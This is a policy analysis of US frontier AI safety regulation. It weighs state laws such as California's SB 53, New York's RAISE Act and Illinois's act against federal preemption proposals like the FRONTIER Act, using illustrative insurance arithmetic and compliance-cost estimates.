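Some invented numbers help show which of these doubts matter most. Suppose federal safeguards are in force half the time and provide 1 unit of protection when they are. Suppose also that a state law provides 0.4 units on its own, but adds nothing while the federal safeguards are in force because it only duplicates them.

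With no state law, there is full protection half the time and none the other half, so the expected protection is 0.50. With a state law, the calculation is:

Expected protection = F + (1 − F) × S × W

Expected protection is F + (1 − F) × S × W, where F is the share of the time that federal safeguards are in force, S is the chance that the state law survives their withdrawal, and W is the share of federal protection that the state law provides. If F is 0.5, S is 0.8 and W is 0.4, expected protection is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.66.

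Now suppose the politics that ends the federal rule also threatens the state law. A hostile Congress might preempt it, or a governor might weaken it to avoid a fight. If these threats reduce the state law's chance of surviving to 40 percent, expected protection falls to 0.58. The state law now adds 0.08 instead of 0.16, so correlated failure halves the value of the hedge.

A law's overall survival record can hide this problem. Here are two laws that are each in force 70 percent of the time:

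| | In force while federal safeguards last | In force after they are withdrawn | In force overall | Expected protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No state law | – | – | – | 0.50 |
| Law A | 60% | 80% | 70% | 0.66 |
| Law B | 100% | 40% | 70% | 0.58 |

Law B looks dependable when the federal government supports AI regulation, but nobody needs it then. Law A gives way to federal rules more often, as California's reporting duty can, but it is twice as valuable because it is more often in force after federal rules are withdrawn. A state law's value as insurance therefore depends on its chance of surviving in years when the federal government is hostile to AI regulation. Evidence from friendlier years is of little use in estimating that chance.

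A state law can also limit the worst case, which the averages don't show. If the federal safeguards go, protection drops to zero without a state law but only to 0.4 with a surviving one. Someone who worries mainly about a catastrophe in an unprotected year might value that difference highly. The law would still have to survive, and the 40 percent would have to be realistic. Doubling the share of federal protection that the state law can provide is worth exactly as much as doubling the law's chance of survival.

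The same arithmetic shows how durable a federal statute would have to be to make up for the loss of state laws. If Congress passed a statute that displaced them completely, expected protection would equal the share of the time that the statute's safeguards were in force. The statute would have to hold 66 percent of the time to match the state law that survives 80 percent of withdrawals, and 58 percent of the time to match the one that survives 40 percent. An act of Congress might meet those targets, since it is harder to undo than an executive order. A statute with stronger powers than Biden's order, such as the power to block a dangerous model, would count for more than 1, so it could be in force less often and still provide more expected protection than the state laws.

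## The case for one national rule, and state efforts to harmonize

The arithmetic above included the protection that state laws provide but not their drawbacks. Critics say these laws create a patchwork of differing rules that one company must meet at the same time. They make four separate complaints: companies pay several times over to comply with similar rules, some state duties contradict each other, the burden helps China catch up with the United States, and a few states govern people who never elected their legislators. States can reduce duplication and contradiction by copying each other's laws, but a Texan affected by a California law would still have no vote in California.

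### Who objects, and to what

The most common complaint is the cost of compliance. In his December 2025 order, printed in the Federal Register, Trump objected to "50 different regulatory regimes" that make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told senators that varying state laws give "more power" to large companies that can afford to comply, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). Writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy argued in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025) that start-ups often have no general counsel or head of policy, so safety protocols and audits take people away from the product.

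Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, complained of "often-conflicting state AI regulations" in a September 2025 statement (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz*). He and Trump also cite competition with China. Trump said that without a single federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race" (quoted in ASIS International, *Trump Signs AI EO*). *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China*, a 2026 opinion article in Fortune, adds that Chinese companies have one national framework, though not a light one.

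Critics say it is unfair for individual states to regulate a national market. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to override state laws on AI development on the grounds that development is an inherently "interstate phenomenon". Perault and Ramaswamy pointed out that New York's RAISE Act could make a company in Seattle or Austin publish safety policies written and carried out outside New York.

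Representative Jay Obernolte makes the narrowest version of the case. In July 2026 he and Lori Trahan turned part of their draft into a bill, which they announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It would require risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports nationwide. Its sponsors accept that the largest developers need rules and object mainly to having several sets of them. Many other critics don't separate that objection from their objection to the rules themselves. If Congress replaced three strict laws with one weak one, companies would save money, but much of the saving would come from weaker requirements rather than uniformity.

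### How many laws there are

State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, but only 144, or 12 percent, became law. Of these, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 27 contained no mandates, and 22 bound only public bodies. The remaining 28 put specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI. Most of those 28 were narrow, and only two, California's and New York's, were frontier safety laws.

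The totals vary with what each tracker includes. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159 AI laws for 2025 (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*), while the National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 measures. The conference also tracked 589 bills aimed at the private sector that year (IAPP, *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*), about half of MultiState's total for all AI bills.

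State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025 but had passed slightly fewer by midyear. In *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, the start-up advocacy group Engine counted more than 1,500 bills in 45 states. Twenty-nine states had enacted AI laws by July 1, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI bills introduced | 1,208 | More than 1,500 | MultiState (2025), Engine (2026) |
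| AI laws enacted by July 1 | 121 | 109 | Brennen |
| Companion-chatbot laws | 2 | 14 by July | Brennen |
| Full frontier safety laws | 2 | 1 (Illinois) | Brennen |

Connecticut also enacted whistleblower protection for frontier developers' employees but did not adopt the other frontier duties. States enacted at least six laws restricting health insurers' use of AI. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, which would have covered hiring among other things, almost disappeared. Connecticut now requires companies that announce mass layoffs to tell the state whether AI was a reason. A California bill on AI in workplace surveillance and employment decisions passed the Assembly in May.

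The patchwork is therefore growing fastest in chatbot law. Those laws share some features, such as a warning that the chatbot is not human, but Brennen found that Republican-backed bills were more likely to have strong age checks and parental controls. In his order, Trump told his advisers not to propose overriding state child safety laws, which include many of the chatbot rules. His plan would leave in place much of the area where state laws differ most, while overriding the frontier laws, which are nearly uniform.

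### What compliance costs

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has published one of the largest estimates. It began with a Common Sense Institute study, which projected that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030 because of its 2024 AI Act (Crenshaw and Richards 2025). The Chamber then used an economic model from REMI to extend the effects to the whole country. If the law reduced productivity by 1 percent, as the institute projected for Colorado, the United States could lose up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030.

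The Chamber estimated what would happen if the whole country had Colorado's law. The result would be the same if Congress had enacted that law, so even if those projections are right, they do not measure the cost of a patchwork of state laws. Colorado has since replaced the law, which never took effect and was not about frontier safety.

Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study that found small companies' profits fell by 12 percent under Europe's privacy law, while large companies' fell by less than 5 percent. This is a good argument for sparing small companies from paperwork. But the same law applies across the European Union, so differences between jurisdictions can explain little of the loss.

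Official estimates are smaller and easier to check. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, reviewed several for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. California had commissioned economists to estimate the cost of new privacy rules that also cover automated decisions. They assumed a company would need 120 hours for its first risk assessment, at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. Changing software so that consumers could opt out of automated decisions would cost another $21,874 to $32,810. But these rules apply to thousands of ordinary businesses, whose duties are quite different from a frontier developer's.

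Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours. Two of them put the first risk assessment at 400 to 580 hours, several times the official figure. In *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* (Rinehart 2025), four language models estimated that another California proposal would cost each company $2 million to $6 million over a decade. These estimates are weak evidence because they were guesses, made without records of what companies had spent. Rinehart described the estimates in the earlier article as "heroic".

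The closest comparison for the frontier laws is a rule that the Commerce Department proposed under Biden's 2023 order. It would have required quarterly reports from companies with advanced models or large computing clusters. Officials expected the rule to take as many as 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. That is 333 hours each for 15 companies, or 1,000 hours each for five. At the $100.61 an hour that California's economists used for lawyers, 333 hours would cost about $33,500.

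This gives a rough idea of what duplication might cost. If complying with each of the three state laws took 333 hours, and none of the work for one state were useful in another, a single national rule would save a developer two sets of work, worth about $67,000 a year. Industry groups said the official estimate was much too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost of the federal rule at up to $815,500 a year. At that price, two extra sets would cost $1.63 million a year, or 0.33 percent of revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year.

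The true cost could be higher, since these figures leave out auditors' fees, registration charges and any delay to a release. Government estimates of paperwork can also be far off in either direction. Rinehart cites a 2018 federal review that found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Still, the three states' laws share so much text that a developer can reuse much of its work, and duplicate paperwork is unlikely to be a serious burden for companies of this size.

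Start-ups have a stronger complaint about other state laws, such as those on chatbots, than about the frontier laws, which put most of their duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. Engine argues that frontier standards still affect start-ups that build on the largest models, but does not estimate how much. Chatbot laws can apply to small companies directly. Georgia's law, for example, covers chatbots embedded in other platforms, and Oregon's lets individuals sue.

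### Whether state duties contradict each other

Two legal duties conflict if nobody can obey both. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, compared the two laws clause by clause for the Future of Privacy Forum. Their main differences add duties without contradicting each other. A developer that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours has also met California's 15-day deadline, and neither registering in New York nor undergoing the audit in Illinois breaks a California rule.

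No frontier developer appears to have faced requirements from two states that it could not both meet. Cruz did not name such a conflict in the September 2025 statement, and neither did Trump in the order. Trump's example involved only one state's law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to give false answers. When he signed the order, Trump also said companies could not get "50 different approvals from 50 different states" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*, 2025). None of the three frontier laws requires approval to release a model.

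Critics have a better case when a state regulates training itself. A company cannot easily train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state may decide what people in other states can buy. According to Engine, Tennessee has made it a felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support, and its courts can order a developer to retrain a model or shut it down. A company could obey that law and every other state's, but it might have to give up a product that the other states allow. The frontier laws mostly require documents, which a company can vary from state to state without changing its model.

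### Competition with China

Trump and Cruz have not put a number on the advantage that state laws give China. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, Cruz instead compared the United States with Europe. He said the two economies were almost the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50 percent larger, because of technology and shale energy. But he blamed Europe's slower growth on its practice of requiring approval in advance, which is an argument against heavy regulation by one government as much as by fifty.

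Developers that sell in Europe already have to meet tougher rules. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared the state bills with foreign frameworks in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It found that the European Union's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any of the state laws.

The Trump administration has itself put safety ahead of sales. On June 12, 2026, it used export controls to block non-U.S. citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. That restricts a company's market far more than requiring it to publish a safety framework. The China argument would be stronger against a state law that delayed releases or made developers retrain their models, or if dozens of states passed substantially different frontier laws.

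### Governing other states' residents

The complaint about fairness does not depend on how much it costs to comply with state laws. Gluck notes that SB 53 is not limited to models developed or used in California, and that Governor Gavin Newsom presented it as a blueprint for places beyond the state. People elsewhere cannot vote out the legislators who wrote it, so someone in Texas could reasonably object to Californians setting the terms for a Texas company.

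How serious this is depends on the rule. A duty to publish a safety framework leaves Texans with the same product and more information about it, whereas a ban on a type of model could take the product away. Blocking state laws without replacing them is also unfair to Californians in one respect, because they would lose a rule their own legislature chose. Courts may decide that the Constitution limits some out-of-state effects, but even a constitutional law can seem unfair to people who had no say in it.

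### The states' reply

States can answer the complaints about duplication and contradiction by harmonizing, which means passing identical or nearly identical laws. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter safety bill, in 2024 and then commissioned expert advice on what to do instead. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended that states try new policies while working toward common rules, which it called "critical to reducing compliance burdens on developers".

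The three frontier laws largely follow that advice. Because they share thresholds, definitions and a list of framework topics, a developer can write one framework for all three states and use one system card as its release report in each. Illinois also requires some of the report to be machine-readable.

States did this without a formal interstate agreement. CSIS found that key state lawmakers coordinated their bills and that many of the same companies, researchers and campaign groups advised on several frameworks at once. Anthropic proposed a transparency framework that it said could work at federal, state or international level. California's text then served as the model for other bills. A Massachusetts proposal uses California's thresholds, but a Michigan proposal would cover developers based on how much they spend on computing and make incident reporting voluntary.

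According to Engine, OpenAI had opposed similar bills but endorsed the one in Illinois, describing it as a kind of reverse federalism in which a few large states set a standard for the rest of the market.

Multistate groups of lawmakers do not always succeed, and opposing a federal bill together is easier for them than passing the same law in each state. In May 2025 Maryland senator Katie Fry Hester and Virginia delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado led a coalition of Democratic state lawmakers against the proposed federal moratorium, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). Colorado's 2024 AI Act was part of a multistate effort, but Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, Connecticut's bill failed twice, and Colorado then replaced its own act.

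### Where the laws still differ

The different reporting deadlines are more a nuisance than an obstacle, because a developer can report to everyone within 72 hours. Its first report to California may then contain less than it would have after 15 days. Near-identical laws are also easy to mix up. CSIS gives the usual deadline in Illinois as 15 days, but the act sets it at 72 hours.

Registration is the clearest case of duplicate paperwork. Over six years, a large developer must file at least three statements in New York and six in Illinois. New York also requires a new statement after any transfer of ownership or material change to the information. The two states could agree on a common form and renewal date without weakening any safeguard.

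States have found it harder to agree on audits. California lawmakers amended SB 53 to drop a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly analysis. New York removed a similar requirement from its bill. Only Illinois kept one, so a developer will not have to pay for the same audit three times. People in every state will be able to read the audit's published summary.

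After a serious incident, a developer must still report separately to each state. The states' laws let a recognized federal standard replace some or all state duties, but they do not let a report filed with one state satisfy another's requirement. Narayan's proposed shared platform would help officials exchange these reports, but the states would also have to agree to accept a single submission.

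The same words could also come to mean different things in different states. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework under SB 53. New York and Illinois impose the same kind of duty, so three attorneys general and three sets of courts may each have to interpret it.

### How copying spreads gaps

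States that copy a law also copy its mistakes. All three frontier laws, for example, share the gap on stolen model weights. New York's original bill would have closed this gap and banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). New York dropped both provisions when it aligned its law with California's.

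The shared computing threshold carries a similar risk. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, listed only three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The list probably misses some models because developers rarely publish these figures. The European Union's strictest duties start at 10^25. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". If he was right, the laws of three states could all miss the same dangerous models.

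CSIS calls the measures that most frameworks share a "minimum common denominator". A state can still add to the common text, as Illinois did with audits. But a gap in all three laws is harder to close than a gap in one, because three legislatures may have to act. New York's DIGIT might be able to require earlier reports of stolen weights through its own rules, but developers would then again face different duties in different states.

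## The case for a federal minimum that states may exceed

The state laws share gaps that a federal statute could close nationwide. Many people who accept this still do not want Congress to preempt state law, and favor a federal minimum that states could exceed. If a later president neglected to enforce the federal rules, developers would still have to comply with state law.

The invented numbers from the insurance argument can illustrate the difference. Suppose Congress passes a statute that keeps federal safeguards in force 70 percent of the time, up from half. If the statute is a ceiling that displaces state law completely, expected protection is 0.70. If it is a floor, and a state law has an 80 percent chance of surviving a federal withdrawal and provides 40 percent of the lost protection, the total is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.80.

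A floor matters most when federal officials stop enforcing a statute that Congress has not repealed. If the statute banned state laws, that ban would remain in force, so developers would owe duties that no federal official enforced, and states could not enforce their own laws. Repealing the whole statute would end the ban, and a state could then enforce its old law again.

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's bill went through two versions that restricted the states more tightly before Trahan proposed a federal floor in November 2026.

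### The June draft

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft released in June, contained a three-year ban on state laws about developing AI models. The draft defined development as everything a developer does to a model before release, including deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Unless Congress renewed them, the ban and the section on independent audits would have expired together, so states would have regained their powers just as the federal audits ended.

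Obernolte and Trahan also worried about policy reversals. In a Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, they wrote that a framework must be able to survive changes in Congress and in administrations. They proposed a single law with support from both parties. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Congresswoman Trahan's office, described the plan as "federalizing" the three frontier laws and listed other state laws that the draft would displace, such as a California requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data.

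The draft might have displaced many more state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI, expected courts to look at what a state law does in practice rather than how it is worded. The precedent was *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because in practice it regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from doing. By the same logic, a state law about how companies offer chatbots to children could be preempted if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock thought a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material would almost certainly be preempted.

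Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that enacting it unchanged would do more harm than good, mainly because it would block laws that states might otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as the risks became harder to deny. Bullock would have accepted "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress removes state rules on a subject only where it supplies a strong federal rule on that subject.

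Others were less willing to bargain. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told Gizmodo that the bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a bipartisan letter against the preemption clause.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte introduced a shorter bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. It would preempt fewer state laws than the draft and is stronger on safety. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. It would leave alone general laws, laws protecting minors, and rules on how state governments buy and use AI.

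In return, the bill would give the federal government powers that no state has. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order could last up to 45 days, and later ones up to 90 days each. The bill shortens the deadline for ordinary incident reports from the draft's 15 days to 72 hours, which removes the conflict with New York and Illinois. It also adds registration, which the Future of Privacy Forum had noted was missing from the draft.

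The FRONTIER Act's ban on state laws has no expiry date, and parts of it reach beyond frontier models. The incident-reporting clause covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whatever the model's size. If a state required developers to report when a medical chatbot harmed a patient, federal law might block that rule without requiring a report itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, raised this risk for laws protecting patients and consumers in its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

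The ban would not expressly displace a state law that only prohibited the release of unreasonably dangerous models, because such a law would involve no disclosure, audit or report. The bill's text therefore removes the states' mild rules but leaves room for harsh ones, although a court might still infer that such a prohibition conflicted with the federal emergency power.

### What "new" does to laws already passed

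The June draft clearly covered existing laws, because under it, states could not "continue in effect" any law on model development. The July bill drops that phrase and instead bars "new" obligations, so it is unclear whether SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would survive.

If "new" means later than the federal act, all three laws survive and only later additions are preempted. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, describes it as taking precedence over "new state laws". If "new" means additional to the federal duties, states could keep rules that duplicate the federal ones but not rules that go further, which would make the federal duties a maximum rather than a minimum. A court could also decide that any duty specific to AI developers is new because general law would not impose it, in which case all three laws would lose their main provisions.

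The sponsors seem to have intended a broad effect. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the three state laws as examples of what the clause is "aimed at". The bill's wording partly supports this reading. It forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such rules, and the ban on enforcement would add little if it covered only laws that states could not adopt anyway. But a summary is not part of the statute, and judges who put the text first would give it little weight. If Congress wants to remove the three laws, it can name them or restore the June wording.

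Even the reading most favorable to the states would freeze their laws as they stood when the federal act was enacted. New York's DIGIT office could not safely use its power to add reporting requirements. The Illinois legislature approved audit requirements in 2026, but nobody has to comply with them until January 2028. If the federal act passed in 2027, a developer could argue that the audit duty was new because it had not yet taken effect, and Illinois could reply that the law imposing it had already been enacted.

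### Preemption now, audits later

ARI also objected that the ban on state laws would start as soon as the bill became law, while the private market meant to check developers' safety efforts would take years to build.

The bill's own deadlines show how long this could take. If it became law on July 1, 2027, the main steps would be:

- **July 1, 2027:** The ban on new state obligations begins. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model.
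- **December 28, 2027:** The Commerce Department must have written its rules for safety frameworks and for licensing verifiers, and opened a channel for incident reports.
- **July 1, 2028:** Large developers must have published a framework, registered, and hired an auditor to check that they follow it.
- **One year after the first license:** The largest developers must hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

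If Commerce granted the first license in July 2028, the largest developers would have until July 2029 to hire a verifier, whose first report might not arrive until 2030. If Commerce never licensed anyone, the duty to hire a verifier would never begin, but states could not impose their own version of that duty. An administration that disliked the system could stall it without repealing anything, although someone might sue over the delay.

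How much the public would lose in the meantime depends on how the word "new" is interpreted. If the three state laws survived, developers would keep publishing frameworks and reporting incidents to the states while the federal government prepared. If the bill displaced them, no law would require a framework for up to a year, and there might be no working channel for incident reports for about six months. Illinois's audits would never start, and the federal compliance audits would begin six months later than Illinois's would have.

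ARI is therefore right to say "years" about judging whether safeguards are adequate, but not about the compliance audit. No state yet requires that judgment, but states would lose the chance to create a system for it themselves, as Virginia has begun to consider by ordering a study.

Congress could fix most of this by delaying each part of the ban on state laws until the matching federal duty takes effect. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* goes further and proposes that states keep their full authority until Congress has enacted and implemented a strong framework. It also proposes that the government do the safety checks at first, because no independent market for them exists yet.

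### State enforcement of a federal rule

Trahan's office also offered state enforcement as an answer to the fear of federal retreat. Under both versions, state attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' reports and could sue to enforce the federal rules. The office explained in June that this would give one standard several enforcers, "so the federal government isn't a single point of failure".

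State attorneys general could enforce the FRONTIER Act even if the Justice Department did nothing. They could seek an injunction and up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. Any state could do this without passing a frontier AI law of its own.

But it depends on federal cooperation in ways that a state law does not. States would opt in under rules that the Commerce Department "may" write but is not required to. If the federal attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop while the federal one continued. A Justice Department friendly to a developer could bring its own case and settle it cheaply. The state could resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits.

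Commerce could also raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. It would have to justify any increase in terms of catastrophic risk. An administration that made a persuasive enough case could reduce the number of companies that states could sue.

### The November floor

On November 19, Trahan released a revised summary that turned the clause into "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill would leave more protective state laws in force. Its full text was still unreleased ten days later. The SAFE AI Act, a separate bill outlined by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would also keep stronger state rules.

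The change would protect future state laws better than present ones. If the revision keeps the July bill's safety duties, few parts of the existing frontier laws are stricter than the federal version:

| Subject | State laws | FRONTIER Act, July text | Is a state law stricter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours in New York and Illinois, 15 days in California | 72 hours | No |
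| Theft of model weights that injures nobody | Normally no report | Report required | No |
| Yearly compliance audit | Illinois only, from 2028 | All large developers | Illinois, because its audit also covers release reports and public statements |
| Outside judgment on whether safeguards are adequate | None | Very large developers | No |
| Penalty for not registering | $1,000 a day in New York and Illinois | $10,000 a day | No |
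| Whistleblower protection | California and Illinois | None | Yes, and the July ban does not cover it |

A clause that saved only "more protective" state laws could weaken a federal floor as insurance, because a state law can be a useful backup even if it is weaker than the federal one. California's 15-day deadline adds little while the federal government enforces a 72-hour one, but it would be valuable if that enforcement stopped. The clause might preempt California's rule because it was the weaker of the two. As long as the federal deadline stayed on the books, a court comparing the two texts could still find California's rule weaker, even if nobody enforced the federal one.

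Removing a state rule that is weaker than the federal minimum does little for companies. It would save a developer one filing, but the public would lose a second enforcer. A federal minimum designed to protect against federal reversal would preserve weaker and identical state laws as well as stronger ones, and would displace a state law only if a company could not obey both it and the federal law.

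### An example: a faster deadline for fewer companies

Suppose federal law gives all frontier developers 72 hours to report stolen model weights, and a state passes a law that gives those with more than $500 million in annual revenue only 24 hours. Suppose also that five of the eight frontier developers are that large.

One of the five companies discovers a theft. The state requires a report within 24 hours, while federal law allows 72. The company argues in court that the state law is less protective because it leaves out three developers that the federal law covers.

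If the judge compares the two laws as a whole, the company has a respectable argument. The state law requires any reports from five companies two days sooner, the federal law covers three more companies, and there is no obvious way to decide which is worth more. If the company won, the five largest developers would have two extra days to report, and the public would gain no added protection from the three smaller ones.

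It makes more sense to compare the duties each company owes. The federal rule still binds the three smaller developers, so the state law's narrower coverage does not reduce their duties. For the other five, the state's 24-hour limit is stricter than the federal 72-hour limit. Under this approach, the state law survives and the public benefits from both laws.

Real laws would produce the same problem, because they define a large developer differently. The three states define it as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The July bill requires more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both measured over three years. A frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over that period would be large in New York but not under the federal bill. One with $100 million in annual revenue that had spent $2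 billion would be large only under the federal bill.

Counting the companies covered or the hours allowed for reporting does not always show which law is more protective. A very early report of a theft may contain little useful information, and writing it may distract the people trying to contain the theft. A company could therefore argue in good faith that a 24-hour rule makes the public less safe. Someone would have to decide whether "more protective" means a stricter duty or a better result.

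By default, the courts would decide whether federal law preempts a state law. A developer could ask a judge to block the state law, or raise preemption as a defense when the state sued. Judges do not answer to the president, which makes them useful for settling these disputes if the federal government has turned against AI safety rules. But a case could take years, and two courts might disagree.

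Congress could instead let the Commerce Department decide. That would be quicker and produce one answer for the whole country, but it would also let an administration that was abandoning the federal safeguards decide whether the state ones could stay. This is the correlated failure that halved the value of the state law in the earlier example. If Congress wants Commerce's technical advice, it can ask for an opinion and leave the decision to a court.

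California applies a similar test in the other direction when it decides whether to recognize federal reporting standards. If federal and state officials each judged the other's rule to be weaker, a developer would have to follow both until a court ruled.

### Objections from both sides

Supporters of uniform rules reply that a federal minimum would not produce them. A developer now subject to three state frontier AI laws would be subject to a federal one as well. King argues that a national framework is best where state laws would duplicate reporting work or, worse, contradict each other. A federal minimum would not prevent duplication or stop one state from setting terms for the rest.

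Industry's best-known figure comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, which estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. It covers state AI laws in general, most of which have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Displacing three similar laws for a handful of large developers would save a tiny fraction of the total, so the estimate is of little use in deciding whether states should be allowed to exceed a federal minimum.

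The political objection to a floor is stronger. In the June draft, Obernolte accepted serious federal duties in exchange for Trahan accepting preemption. If industry and its allies in Congress get no relief from state law, they have less reason to support the federal duties, and the floor may not pass. Bullock thinks that only the federal government has the expertise and resources to run a demanding oversight system, and that it needs to start building one soon. On that view, giving up some state rules could be worth it if the federal law could not pass otherwise.

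Opponents of any preemption worry that a floor clause would give companies a new argument in court, and that state officials may hesitate to enforce a law while judges decide whether it is protective enough. Courts could also find implied preemption, as the Supreme Court did in *Geier*. ARI therefore wants a statute that rules out implied preemption and resolves any ambiguity in favor of the states.

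Congress could go further by setting national duties without a preemption clause and adding a sentence that preserves state law. To avoid a state law, a company would then have to show a real conflict between its federal and state duties, which would be difficult if both mainly required it to publish documents and report incidents. Every developer would still have to meet the federal minimum, and nobody would need to decide whether a state law was "more protective". But this approach would offer industry even less than Trahan's version, so it would probably be the hardest of these bills to pass.

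## Whether a few states' rules reach the whole industry

Until Congress passes a national law, developers' legal safety duties come mainly from three states. Many supporters and critics of these laws agree that they reach far beyond those states. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* argues that SB 53 "effectively establishes a national compliance standard" because most major AI companies operate in California. Critics object to this reach. R Street's *America’s AI future lies in the hands of California’s governor* warned that a group of California bills would make every American technology company "de facto subject to California's laws" unless Congress preempted them. Supporters of a federal minimum tend to see more gaps in these laws. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) mainly objects that California has no systematic way to check whether developers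 comply.

### How one state's rule can spread

California can regulate companies that have offices or staff in the state, and it can set rules for what other companies sell there. A company that must follow a California rule may apply it everywhere, because running two versions of a product costs more than running one.

David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, called this the "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* (Josephson 2024), written for a student fellowship at the University of Chicago, separates two forms of it. In the de jure form, other governments copy California's law, as New York and Illinois have done with SB 53. In the de facto form, companies follow California's law elsewhere even though no other government requires it. Josephson's example of the de facto form is California's 1986 law on warning labels for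 chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. A manufacturer could leave the California market, label only the goods it sold there, or label everything, and many people outside the state have seen the labels.

The evidence for the effect is mixed. Vogel's main case was car emissions. Congress let California set stricter standards in 1970 and raised the national ones to California's level in 1990, and in 1994 twelve eastern states asked to adopt California's newer rules. But Congress has given no such permission for SB 53. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, looked beyond cars at the cost of reducing pollution in each state from 1977 to 1994, and found "at best a minor role for California". Their result is evidence against the idea that states generally follow California, but it is less informative about whether companies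 do.

In *Exporting Standards* (2014), which is mainly about the European Union, the legal scholar Anu Bradford lists five conditions under which to expect the de facto form: a large market, the capacity to enforce rules, a preference for strict rules, a target of regulation that cannot easily move away, and conduct that a company cannot cheaply divide between markets.

### California's market and its share of the industry

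California had 39 million people and an annual output of $3.6 trillion in early 2022, according to Josephson. Only the United States as a whole, China, Japan and Germany had larger economies. The United States Studies Centre reported in late 2025 that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies were in the state. Far fewer companies build frontier models, and Brookings estimated that SB 53 covers about five to eight large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. This concentration helps explain why the Carnegie Endowment names California and the federal government as the two jurisdictions best able to bind frontier developers.

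According to Bradford, whether a company can ignore a market's rules depends on how much it sells there compared with elsewhere. American carmakers could ignore a European rule on recyclable car parts because they sold almost no cars in Europe. Few AI developers could ignore California's rules for that reason. Suppose a developer with $500 million in annual revenue earns 5 percent of it, or $25 million, from Californians. Even industry's high estimate of the cost of complying with the proposed federal reporting rule, $815,500 a year, is only 3.3 percent of that $25 million, so leaving California to avoid a similar cost would make no sense.

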